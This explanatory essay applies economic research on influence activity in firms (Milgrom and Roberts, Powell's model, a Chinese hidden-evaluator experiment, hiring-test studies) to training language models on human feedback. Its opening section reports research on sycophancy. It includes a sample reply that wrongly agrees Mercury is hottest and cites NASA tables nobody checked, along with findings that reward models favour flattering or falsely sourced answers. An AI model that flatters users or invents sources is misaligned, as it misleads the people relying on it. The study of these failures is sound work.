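# Organizational remedies for influence activity, applied to training AI on feedback

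## How feedback training works and where a rater can be swayed

Influence activity is effort a person puts into swaying a decision maker's judgement in their own favor instead of into the work itself. An employee who wants a promotion can do the job better or spend time making the manager think well of them, and a firm that promotes on the manager's judgement gets some of both. Economists began to model the problem in the 1980s and pointed to remedies organizations already used: fixing the rules of a decision in advance, limiting access to the person who decides, and giving the evaluation to somebody else.

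Developers of large language models face a related problem. A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and its developers then train it further on judgements of its answers. People supply many of those judgements, and they often like answers that agree with them. The best-studied result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

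A user asks which planet is the hottest and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Mercury, since it's closest to the Sun." The right answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere keeps its surface at about 465 °C, hotter than Mercury at midday. A model can correct the user and explain the effect of the atmosphere, or it can reply that the user is quite right, that Mercury gets the most heat because it is closest to the Sun, and that NASA's temperature tables confirm it. The scores these replies receive determine which one becomes more common after training.

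### From comparisons to a score

The model being trained is called the policy model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained one, InstructGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same stages as the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training starts with imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and the policy model learned to produce similar ones. Next, the policy model wrote several outputs for the same prompt, and a rater, a human who scores or compares outputs, ranked four to nine of them. On the planet question, a rater at this stage would see the correction and the confident agreement side by side and say which is better.

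Raters are slow and expensive, so a second model learns to predict them. This reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Its developers fit the numbers so that the gap between two outputs matches how often raters prefer one to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Raters should split evenly between two outputs with equal scores, and should pick the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time when it leads by one point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, describes this step as one that "converts human comparative judgments into a learned objective".

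In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discourages the policy model from producing nonsense that scores well. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model therefore applied the raters' habits, good or bad, to prompts that no rater had seen.

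Developers usually repeat these steps. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic updated both models with new human comparisons roughly every week. Some developers also replace the rater with a model judge, a language model instructed to score outputs directly. Raters, reward models, model judges and programs that compute scores are all evaluators, and the policy model's training depends on them in the same way.

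The effect on the planet question follows from a short calculation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the known ideal solution to the last step:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the training, or how far the developers let the score outweigh the penalty for drift. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about Mercury in 20 of 100 attempts and corrects the user in the other 80. If agreement scores one point higher, its share rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. If the correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to about 8% at β = 1. A one-point advantage for agreement has little effect on a starting model that almost always gets the planet right, raising agreement from 1% to less than 3% at β = 1. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the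 direction of the change depends on which kind of answer scores higher.

### Why no intention is needed

That calculation ignores why an answer scored well. Accurate explanations and pleasant impressions both raise the score, so training reinforces both. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) contains a simple formal version of this, though for programs that design their successors rather than for feedback training. Each program has some real capability and some skill at manipulating its evaluator. The two vary independently, and the program's success is their sum, so selection raises both. The model doesn't cover harder cases like the planet question, where the user holds a false belief and an answer cannot both please them by confirming it and be correct.

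Evidence that a model is sycophantic doesn't show that it wants approval. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in its account of behavioral selection that a pattern spreads in a model to the extent that the behavior it produces causes the pattern to be selected. On that account, "motivation" is shorthand for predicting what a model outputs, not a claim about a mechanism inside it.

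Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then drew N new answers from a model and kept only the one with the highest score. As N grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on the questions where agreement had the higher average and fell on the others. Selecting by score was enough to increase sycophancy on the first group of questions, without any learning or planning by the model that wrote the answers.

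How often an agreeing answer scores higher also depends on the answer it is compared with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for its assistant Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a convincing agreeing answer above a bare correction for 95% of them. When the correction explained the mistake, the agreeing answer usually scored lower, though on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably overstates the pull of agreement, since the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections were short and written by people. For the planet question, "No, it's Venus" is likely to do much worse than an answer that explains about the atmosphere.

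The same researchers do not attribute sycophancy to the reward alone. Some forms of it increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the earlier stages must have contributed. Later researchers raise a separate concern that training on ratings can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them.

### Four places where the score can move

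In the planet example, four things can shift the score without any change in whether the answer is right.

The user's framing, which precedes the model's response, consists of cues in the user's message about which answer would please. Here the cue is "I'm fairly sure it's Mercury", so an evaluator who reads it knows which reply will disappoint. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of the comparisons that Bai's team had collected, describing each pair of responses by 23 features. They found that a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of the rater's choice. Each feature had a small effect, however, of at most about 6 percentage points.

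The most recent measurement also shows a modest effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far responses validate the user in three collections of human comparisons. They then compared the share of pairs in which raters chose the more validating response with the share in which they chose the less validating one. The more validating response led by 10.6 percentage points in the data from Bai's team; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. Much of that lean is legitimate, since it often appears where the user was right.

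Even a small preference among raters can matter after training. A 56-to-44 preference for agreement corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. In the ideal formula above, strong training (β = 5) with that gap would raise agreement from 20% to about 45%.

The policy model can also sway a rater by making claims about its own answer. The sycophantic reply about Mercury ends by citing NASA's tables. The model never checked them, but a rater who sees only the text can't know that, and looking it up takes time. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Their reward models failed in a similar way on a test question about American presidential elections. They strongly favored a response that opened with "I did a Google search" and gave a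 fluent but partly wrong account over one that admitted ignorance. Among its errors was a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The example is only suggestive, because people wrote both responses and the false one was also longer and more detailed, which may explain part of the preference.

Raters also have discretion over what counts and how much. Suppose the correction about Venus is accurate but a little curt, while the agreement is warm but wrong. A rater told to choose the "more helpful" response must decide how much weight to give warmth. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every such choice as an interpretation, in which the rater settles which principle has priority in that case. Bai's team deliberately let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same comparisons,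 they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how raters use this freedom. They took 21 principles for the conduct of a chatbot and had the language model GPT-4o decide, for each principle separately, which of two responses it favored. When all the principles that favored a response favored the same one, the rater should have had nothing left to decide. Human raters nonetheless chose the other response in 28.9% of such cases in the harmlessness part of the Anthropic data, and in 14.4% in a second safety dataset. These figures are hard to read as error rates, because the raters had not worked from those 21 principles and the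 consensus came from GPT-4o's own verdicts. When GPT-4o acted as the rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect. The human figures do show that raters have considerable room to be swayed by something other than the stated standard, such as an appealing tone.

Last, the person rating an answer may also be the person it pleases. Bai's raters wrote the messages and then picked the response they liked better. A rater who wrote that Mercury is the hottest planet, and believed it, would be judging a correction of their own mistake. At OpenAI the raters mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written, so the overlap was smaller. Shapira's team conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this. The margins that Bhattacharjee's team found give the conjecture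 some support, since they are largest where raters played the user's role, but the three collections also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

Separating raters from users does not remove the problem entirely. The raters Sharma's team recruited judged replies to other people's misconceptions and could not look anything up. They still sometimes chose the answer that agreed with the misconception, and did so more often as the misconceptions got harder. A rater who shares the user's belief about Mercury will favor the agreeing answer without any wish to please. Separation also has a drawback, which Ouyang and colleagues note: a rater who did not write the prompt may misread what the user wanted.

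Organizations have remedies for problems like each of these, and the question is which of them work on a language model in training and what drawbacks they have. In the planet example, an evaluator who never reads the user's remark about Mercury cannot reward agreement with it, but also cannot tell that the best answer explains why closeness to the Sun doesn't settle the matter. A rule that marked down agreement would have marked down the right answer if the user had guessed Venus.

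## Influence costs in firms and the remedies Milgrom and Roberts proposed

The economic theory of influence activity grew out of a puzzle about the size of firms. Independent companies that trade with each other have to bargain, which wastes time and sometimes fails. Departments of a single company can avoid this because somebody above them can settle disputes by order. The puzzle is why one enormous company doesn't do everything, leaving its departments alone when they work well and stepping in only when that helps.

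Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that the power to overrule decisions is itself costly, because people who care about a decision will put effort into getting whoever holds that power to rule in their favor. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988), Milgrom worked out the consequences for employment. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), he and Roberts asked how an organization should respond. They later extended the argument to government and to the boundaries between firms in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990).

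### Why the decision maker has to listen

The 1988 paper by Milgrom and Roberts assumes that the information an organization needs for a decision is directly available only to members with a personal stake in the outcome. Suppose a company is deciding whether to expand one of its plants. The plant's manager knows the order book, the state of the machines and how much overtime the workers will accept, but the manager's pay and standing depend on the plant's size. Head office could ask somebody with nothing to gain, but that person would know much less. The rater in the planet example had a similar problem, since the only evidence about NASA's tables came from the reply that cited them.

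Milgrom explains why employees care about what happens after they are hired. If a contract compensated workers for every later event, they wouldn't mind who got the promotion or which office closed. Efficient contracts usually don't do this when changing jobs is costly. Later decisions therefore leave winners and losers, the losers can't easily leave, and everyone affected has reason to spend working time trying to sway the outcome.

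In their 1990 chapter, Milgrom and Roberts distinguish influence costs from the harm that people in authority do on their own initiative, by taking bribes, favoring a protégé, or meddling because they feel they are paid to manage. An organization can reduce that harm by appointing wise and honest people and giving them a reason to care about its performance. Influence costs remain because even a wise and honest boss has to rely on people who have something to gain.

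### Three kinds of cost

The most direct influence cost is employees' time. Candidates for a promotion polish their credentials at the expense of their current job. Employees slant what they report to head office or keep information from colleagues, and some spend hours working out which decisions are coming and how they might be affected. Influence activity can also take the form of caution. Milgrom and Roberts cite the economist Bengt Holmström on managers who avoid risky but profitable investments because a failure would look bad to the people who judge them.

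The second cost is that shaded information can lead to worse decisions. A boss who knows what a subordinate wants can often discount the report and still decide well. This fails when the boss can't tell what the subordinate wants, or when the material is too complicated to infer the facts from the report. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the United States Congress, which depends on the military for information about what the military needs. The spending requests reflect rivalry between the services, officers' career ambitions and real concern for national security, and Congress can't separate these motives. Even if it knew everybody's motives, it would still have to guess what facts they were holding back.

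The third influence cost comes from the policies a firm adopts to discourage lobbying. A firm that restricts communication makes some decisions without information it could have had. If it promotes by a fixed rule, it will put less qualified people in some key jobs, and if it holds pay to a fixed scale, it will lose valued employees who can earn more elsewhere. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs because a firm would not adopt such policies if nobody lobbied. An organization with no visible lobbying may therefore still have high influence costs from the policies that prevent it.

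### Why a promise to ignore lobbying fails

The obvious remedy is for the decision maker to ignore attempts at influence, and to punish them if that isn't enough. Milgrom and Roberts assume that organizations do this wherever they can, but timing often prevents it.

Suppose a manager encourages hard work by promising the next promotion to the most productive worker. A year later, the work is done and the manager's decision can no longer affect it. Another candidate, with better training and credentials, looks likely to do the new job better, so the manager's best choice is to break the promise. The workers can foresee this from the start, so some of them spend their time on credentials instead of output.

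Game theorists say such a promise is not "subgame perfect", which means that the person who made it would not want to carry it out when the time came. A contract that covered every possible situation would solve the problem, but nobody can write one, and a manager who can make exceptions will be tempted to make them. The manager in the example behaves sensibly at every step, because the credentials are hard to ignore when they really do contain information about who would do the job better.

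A fixed rule therefore works only if something stops the decision maker from dropping it at the last minute. In *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (2013), the Northwestern University economist Michael Powell describes several ways to arrange this. Executives may overload their schedules or place their offices far from the people who want their attention. A firm can also give the decision to a stubborn person who follows the rules, or decide before the useful information arrives. All of these practices make it difficult for the decision maker to use information that would be tempting later, though they look like poor management.

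### Access, criteria and pay

Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 paper describes three ways an organization can discourage influence activity. It can limit access to decision makers and participation in decisions. It can change its criteria to favor people who do well at productive work. Or it can pay people directly for spending their time in the way it wants.

In the promotion example, limiting access might mean that the manager refuses to discuss the job with any of the candidates. Changing the criteria might mean giving past output more weight than it deserves as a predictor of success in the new job. The firm will then sometimes promote the wrong person, but workers will improve their chances more by spending time on output and less by spending it on credentials. Paying for effort would mean adding a bonus for output without changing how the firm decides promotions.

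Milgrom and Roberts show that an efficiently designed organization uses the bonus only as a last resort, always adjusting participation and criteria first. The likely reason is that a small change in the criteria does the firm almost no harm, whereas even a small bonus has a real cost. Shifting a little weight from credentials to output changes the result only when two candidates were nearly equal, and then it hardly matters to the firm which one gets the job. It still matters a great deal to the candidates, so the shift affects how they spend their time.

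Milgrom similarly concluded that an organization should limit discretion above all in decisions that greatly affect who gets what but have little effect on the organization itself. Suppose two equally able employees both want a transfer to the same city. The firm loses almost nothing by giving the transfer to the one with more seniority, and it saves the hours both would have spent making their case. Choosing the head of a division is much harder. A rigid rule could put the wrong person in charge and do the firm real damage, but a flexible one invites lobbying.

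### Seniority, flat pay and the edges of the firm

Seniority is an unusually good promotion criterion for limiting influence activity, because lobbying cannot change when an employee joined the firm. Milgrom and Roberts describe its use in Japanese firms as of 1990, alongside lifetime employment for key decision makers, small pay differences among people of the same age and relatively low pay for senior executives. Because pay was so even and promotion so predictable, employees had little to gain personally from a given investment or appointment. The firms could therefore involve them widely in decisions without prompting them to compete for advantage.

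Lockstep promotion, in which everyone moves up on the same schedule, works in a similar way. The law professor Adam Badawi, in *Lobbying, Pandering, and Information in the Firm*, mentions it as a policy that sharply reduces the gains from lobbying. He also mentions the opposite approach of giving a decision to the people who care about it most, who then have nobody to lobby. But those people may want something that is bad for everyone else.

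An organization can also reduce influence activity by changing its boundaries. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that companies spin off unprofitable subsidiaries partly to stop the subsidiaries' managers from lobbying for money to cover losses they should be cutting. Some universities make each school responsible for its own revenue and spending. The faculty of one school can still complain that another pays better, but they gain less by it because the university can't easily move money between schools. Milgrom and Roberts interpret legal limits on damages as another way to discourage influence activity, since a cap reduces what litigants can win by spending heavily on novel arguments.

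Milgrom and Roberts's main case is the conglomerate Tenneco, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses tied to production. A Tenneco executive explained that the company had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone, and within a year Houston had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Tenneco could no longer maintain it as a distinct unit. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that employees in other divisions may have envied Houston's pay and made an exception for Houston hard to maintain, or that Tenneco's executives may have thought they could cut pay and disbelieved the warnings. Only the first explanation involves influence activity, and we can't tell from one acquisition which is right. Under either explanation, the problem arose because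 someone had the authority to intervene.

Such authority can take up a lot of time, as it did at IBM. Powell recounts that in 1984 the company took power away from its personal computer division in Boca Raton, Florida. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week in Armonk, New York, seeking approvals and dealing with internal politics. IBM later changed its reporting structure, which reduced the scope for this but also contributed to the loss of its early lead in personal computers.

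### Powell's model of a signal that people can push

The arguments so far show that influence activity exists and that rules can reduce it, but not how much of it to expect or when a rule does more good than harm. Powell answers both questions with a model that rests on simple assumptions. The version described here dates from 2013, and Powell published the paper in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2015.

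Two managers depend on each other, and two decisions affect them both. Powell's example is a supplier and the company that sells the finished product. The supplier's manager wants the product to be known for durability, because that shows off the materials, while the seller's manager prefers novelty. Both want the product to succeed, but that depends on customers' tastes, which neither knows. They learn about those tastes from focus groups, and either manager can slant the questions.

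Picture customers' taste as a point on a scale, with higher numbers for a stronger liking for durability. The focus groups then produce this signal:

signal = true state + influence + noise

The true state is customers' real taste, influence is the amount by which the managers have pushed the result, and noise is chance error. Whoever controls a decision forms the best estimate of the true state from the signal, and then chooses what they themselves prefer given that estimate. How far they trust the signal depends on how much they already knew:

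weight on the signal = precision of the signal / (prior precision + precision of the signal)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when the possible values lie close together. The prior precision measures how much the managers knew before the focus groups met, and the signal's precision is higher when it contains less chance error. A weight of 0 means that the decision maker ignores the focus groups, and a weight of 1 means that the decision maker relies entirely on their corrected result.

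The amount of influence then follows in three steps. Pushing the signal by one point moves each decision by the weight. The gain from moving a decision is larger the further it lies from what the manager wants, and larger the more the manager cares. The cost of pushing rises with the square of the effort, because a manager gives up dull tasks first and important ones later. The manager pushes until the next bit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which gives:

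influence = decisions not controlled × disagreement × stake × weight on the signal

Disagreement is the distance between the two managers' ideal decisions, and stake is how much the influencing manager loses as a decision moves away from their ideal. Suppose the downstream manager controls both decisions, on advertising and on packaging, and the upstream manager wants each to be 1.5 points closer to durability. The upstream manager's stake is 1, the prior precision is 1, and the signal's precision is 4, so the weight on the signal is 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. The upstream manager then pushes the focus-group result by 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4 points. This is a large push, since customers' true taste typically differs from the prior guess by only about 1 point.

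Every term in the formula corresponds to something a firm can change, and Powell discusses what each change costs.

| Term | How a firm can lower it | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions not controlled | Give each manager some of the decisions | Having the manager who cares most decide everything |
| Disagreement | Follow a narrow strategy on which the managers agree | Profitable work outside that strategy |
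| Stake | Weaken incentive pay, or keep operations small | Motivation, or the gains from growing |
| Weight on the signal | Close the door to the signal, or hire consultants to learn more independently | What the signal would have revealed, or the consultants' fees |

### A decision maker who is not fooled

The downstream manager in this model knows the upstream manager's wishes and can work out that the slanted questions add 2.4 to the result. If the focus groups report 3.4, the downstream manager subtracts 2.4 to get 1, then multiplies by 0.8 because the result contains some chance error. The estimate is 0.8, the same as if nobody had slanted the questions and the downstream manager had known that. Powell calls this correction "interpretive adjustment", a term from the organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March.

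The upstream manager keeps slanting the questions, although this changes neither decision, because stopping would make things worse for them. If they stopped, the focus groups would report the honest figure of 1. The downstream manager, unable to see that the questions were fair, would still subtract 2.4, leaving −1.4 and an estimate of −1.12. Both decisions would land almost two points further from durability. The upstream manager would save effort worth 2.88 (half the square of 2.4) but lose about 9.4 on average from the two decisions. They would be better off with some way to guarantee fair questions, and the downstream manager would lose nothing by it.

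In Badawi's more familiar example, investors expect managers to flatter quarterly earnings a little, within the law, and discount the figures accordingly. If a company reports without flattery, investors still apply the discount and conclude that it is in worse shape than it is. Without the discount, managers would gain even more from flattering the figures.

This part of the model makes two assumptions that matter for the rest of the argument. The first is that the decision maker corrects for influence by the right amount. The raters in Bai's study did not correct enough, since they often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, and in such cases influence distorts the decision as well as wasting effort. The second is that influence shifts the signal by a fixed amount without making it noisier. Powell acknowledges that this rules out the problem of Congress and the military,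 in which the decision maker can't unscramble the information at all. The model therefore covers wasted effort and the drawbacks of countermeasures, but not worse decisions caused by influence itself.

Powell also leaves out the possible benefits of influence activity. People who want to persuade others have to be credible, and may gather useful facts to make their case. The economist Laux, who studied how firms divide up investment budgets, observes that most of this literature treats influence as wasteful. In Laux's model, the firm has to preserve its managers' incentive to gather information.

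### When a closed door is better than an open one

We can use the model to calculate when a firm should shut out a useful signal. Under Powell's open-door policy, the managers see the focus-group result, with the consequences described above. Under the closed-door policy, no signal arrives for anyone to influence, so influence activity falls to zero and the downstream manager makes both decisions using only the prior guess.

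Suppose both managers have a stake of 1. With the door open, the estimate of customers' taste has an average squared error of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. With the door closed it is 1. Across both managers and both decisions, closing the door costs 1.6 in worse decisions and saves the 2.88 of wasted effort, so the firm should close it. If the managers disagreed by only 0.5 points, the upstream manager would push by 0.8, the waste would come to 0.32, and the firm should keep the door open. The general condition for closing it, when one manager controls both decisions, is:

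weight × prior precision > sum of the two stakes / (2 × (stake of the manager without control)² × disagreement²)

In the first case the left side is 0.8 and the right side about 0.44.

A more precise signal can therefore be a reason to close the door to it. If the disagreement is 1.1 points and everything else is unchanged, the waste is about 1.55, slightly below the 1.6 the firm would lose by closing the door, so the door should stay open. If better focus groups then raise the signal's precision from 4 to 9, the decision maker relies on them more, the upstream manager slants the questions harder, and the waste rises to 1.96. The firm would now lose 1.8 by closing the door, so it does better without the improved focus groups than with them.

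A less precise prior, by contrast, favors an open door. If the disagreement is again 1.5 but the managers know much less in advance, with a prior precision of 0.25 instead of 1, the upstream manager pushes harder and the waste rises to about 4. But the signal is now worth about 7.5, because the decision maker would know very little without it. A closed door suits a decision maker who already has most of the relevant knowledge. Powell also allows the firm to close the door partway by adding noise to the signal, which makes it less reliable.

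Dividing the decisions is sometimes better than either policy. If each manager controls one decision, each pushes the signal by 1.2 points to sway the other. The total push is still 2.4, but two people give up their least important tasks instead of one person giving up important ones. The cost is 0.72 for each manager, or 1.44 together, a little less than the 1.6 cost of a closed door. When the disagreement grows to 2 points, dividing control costs 2.56, and the firm does better with one person in charge who has stopped listening. Dividing control also has less advantage when one manager cares much more than the other, since half the decisions then go against that manager.

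Powell warns that this can make comparisons between firms misleading. Rigid rules make sense where disagreement is strong, and strong disagreement lowers performance whatever the rules are. Firms with rigid rules will therefore tend to do worse than other firms, even if each has chosen the best policy for its situation. In that case, forcing a struggling firm to relax its rules would make it worse off. The argument assumes that firms choose their rules well, and Powell accepts that some may keep bad ones because their managers are mistaken or don't know of anything better.

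## Evidence on fixed rules and managers' discretion in real organizations

Firms that chose their own rules are hard to compare, so the best evidence on rules and discretion comes from organizations where people were assigned to a method by chance, or where two methods ran side by side. Few researchers have been able to study such organizations. The most direct test so far took place in rural China.

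### An experiment with a hidden evaluator

A national program in China hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year to work in rural townships as clerks, teachers and nurses. The contract lasts two years, and a good assessment can lead to a permanent post, which most of the graduates badly want. Each graduate gets tasks from two supervisors of equal rank, a party leader and an administrative leader. Only one of them gives the assessment that counts, and the graduate normally knows which one. Graduates reportedly try to please that supervisor by working harder on his projects, and sometimes by making his tea or collecting his children from school.

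De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, tested what happens when graduates don't know which supervisor will evaluate them. Two provinces let the researchers randomly choose which of the two supervisors would evaluate each of 3,785 graduates in 788 townships. In September 2017 they told two-thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was. They told the other third only that a random draw at the end of the cycle would decide. They did not tell the supervisors in either group. The following June they surveyed the graduates, both supervisors and up to five colleagues of each graduate, and they later obtained pay and promotion records.

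Hiding which supervisor is the evaluator should change how graduates spend their time. Work that both supervisors value, such as helping villagers claim benefits, improves the assessment whoever gives it. Time spent pleasing one supervisor helps only if he turns out to be the evaluator, so secrecy halves its expected value.

Graduates who knew which supervisor would evaluate them got better marks from him. Making a supervisor the evaluator, instead of his counterpart, raised the score he gave relative to his counterpart's by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.24 standard deviations. On average, the evaluator scored graduates higher than the other supervisor did by about half that amount, since 0.31 is the change in the gap when the two switch roles. When the evaluator was secret, the effect was −0.10 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

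Part of the reason is that graduates shifted their work toward the evaluator. When a supervisor was the known evaluator, graduates were 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from him. The share of tasks they attributed to him was 3 points higher, and they reported improving more in the areas he cared about. None of these differences appeared when the evaluator was secret.

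The evidence suggests that evaluators did not score people more kindly simply because they felt responsible for them. About 65% of the supervisors in the first group did not learn whether they were the evaluator until after they had given their scores, and the gap was almost the same for those who knew as for those who didn't. Hometown ties are a strong source of favoritism in Chinese government, and an evaluator from the graduate's own county scored the graduate 0.19 points higher than other evaluators did when the graduate knew the evaluator's identity, but no higher when it was secret. If the favoritism had started with the evaluator, keeping the identity secret should not have removed it.

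Performance also improved when the evaluator was secret:

| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating, 1–7 | +0.22 points (0.24 standard deviations) |
| Average of the two supervisors' ratings, 1–7 | +0.14 points |
| Evaluator's rating | +0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Other supervisor's rating | +0.22 points |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | +49 yuan (2.3%) |
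| Monthly pay, nurses | +116 yuan (6.2%), about six extra night shifts |

The gain in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the usual gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. These ratings are good evidence because they did not affect promotion and most graduates did not expect anyone to ask for them. They were generous, though, with an average of 71% of colleagues placing the graduate they were rating in the top tenth of the organization. The pay records are useful evidence too because bonuses depend on things like attendance and overtime, but the nurses' figure comes from only 193 people and is imprecise.

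The evidence is weaker on why performance improved. In the researchers' model, tasks done for the evaluator still count as useful work, so the whole gain must come from time that graduates no longer spend on flattery. The researchers could not observe flattery directly. Their closest evidence is that graduates with a secret evaluator were 3 percentage points less likely to name relations with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job. The model also leaves out the possibility that the tasks one leader happens to notice are worth less to the township than the tasks both leaders share.

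Almost a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mainly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, although the rate was similar in both groups. The experiment also covered only one cycle of about nine months. Keeping the evaluator's identity secret worked with two supervisors who knew the graduates about equally well. De Janvry and colleagues note that secrecy might not help if one supervisor is clearly a better judge and the organization can identify that supervisor and commit to using them. The same caveat applies to hiding or randomizing the evaluator in AI training.

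Both groups in this experiment depended on a supervisor's judgement. The evidence on replacing that judgement with a rule comes mostly from hiring.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that employ people in a simple service job, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red according to how well past applicants with similar answers had performed. Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, which matters in a job where half the workers leave within 99 days and the first weeks are paid training.

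Locations adopted the test at different times, and people hired with it stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. To study what happened when managers overruled the test, the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. The exception rate was this count divided by the largest number of exceptions possible with that group of applicants. The average rate was 22%, and some managers made exceptions far more often than others.

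Managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with a 6% shorter stay, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also produced smaller gains at locations where managers often overruled it.

For about a quarter of hires, the researchers could measure output per hour, and they found no sign that frequent exceptions raised it, as they might have if managers were trading shorter stays for better work. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool who were passed over and hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy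 to rely on.

Managers were not assigned at random. The data also include hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored them. The results held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as openings, which makes it less likely that rejected offers explain them. The study compares managers who overruled the test often with managers who overruled it less, so it does not show that firms should hire strictly by the test.

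### When a fixed measure beats judgement

Hoffman and colleagues explain their findings with a model of what a manager wants from a hire:

manager's payoff = (1 − k) × quality + k × personal taste

The number k is 0 for a manager who wants exactly what the firm wants and 1 for a manager who ignores quality. "Taste" covers both favoritism and honest mistakes, such as being impressed by the wrong things in an interview. Managers make exceptions both when they are biased and when they know something the test missed, so a high exception rate alone is not a bad sign. The two cases differ in whether the exceptions turn out well.

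The firm's choice between a rule and a manager then depends on how accurately each ranks the candidates. Accuracy here is a correlation with true quality: 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one no better than chance. If scores and quality roughly follow a bell curve, the gain from hiring the top candidates is proportional to the accuracy of the ranking, and a fixed measure does better than a manager when:

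accuracy of the measure > accuracy of the best estimate the manager could make × faithfulness to that estimate

Faithfulness is the correlation between the manager's actual ranking and the best estimate that the manager's information allows. It falls as k rises.

Suppose a test has an accuracy of 0.4, and a manager who sees the test results and interviews the candidates could reach 0.5. The manager then beats the test only if their faithfulness is above 0.8, so even a mild bias cancels the value of the interview. In a job where managers can learn much more than a test shows, and their best estimate reaches 0.8, a faithfulness just over 0.5 is enough.

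The firms in the hiring study were close to the first case. The work was repetitive and individual, and the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect discretion to be more valuable in skilled work. They cite Li and Agha, who found that human reviewers of scientific proposals supplied useful information that applicants' CVs and other quantitative measures lacked.

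### An exam that predicted nothing and still helped

Faithfulness can also be negative if evaluators gain by choosing badly. This may have happened in Mexico, where the law allowed the teachers' union to choose many new public school teachers. Retiring teachers could commonly pass a post on to a son or daughter, and according to a leaked union document from the state of Oaxaca, a post could cost up to 300,000 pesos, or about $19,000. From 2008 the government filled some vacancies through a national exam instead, and the two methods ran side by side for several years.

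Estrada (2015), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, compared 1,427 small rural secondary schools that took on new teachers in 2010, about 95 of which received teachers hired through the exam. Those schools had lower scores before the new teachers arrived, but the two groups' scores had moved in parallel for five years. The gap closed after the teachers arrived. Estrada estimates that going from no exam-hired teachers to an entirely exam-hired staff raises a school's mathematics scores by 0.52 standard deviations and its Spanish scores by 0.31, and lowers the share of students flagged for copying in the tests by about 6 percentage points.

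These effects are very large. For comparison, Estrada notes that other researchers found a difference of 0.33 in mathematics between the best and worst quarters of teachers in New York City. Estrada's estimate is based on one year of results and a small number of exam-hired teachers, so its exact size is uncertain.

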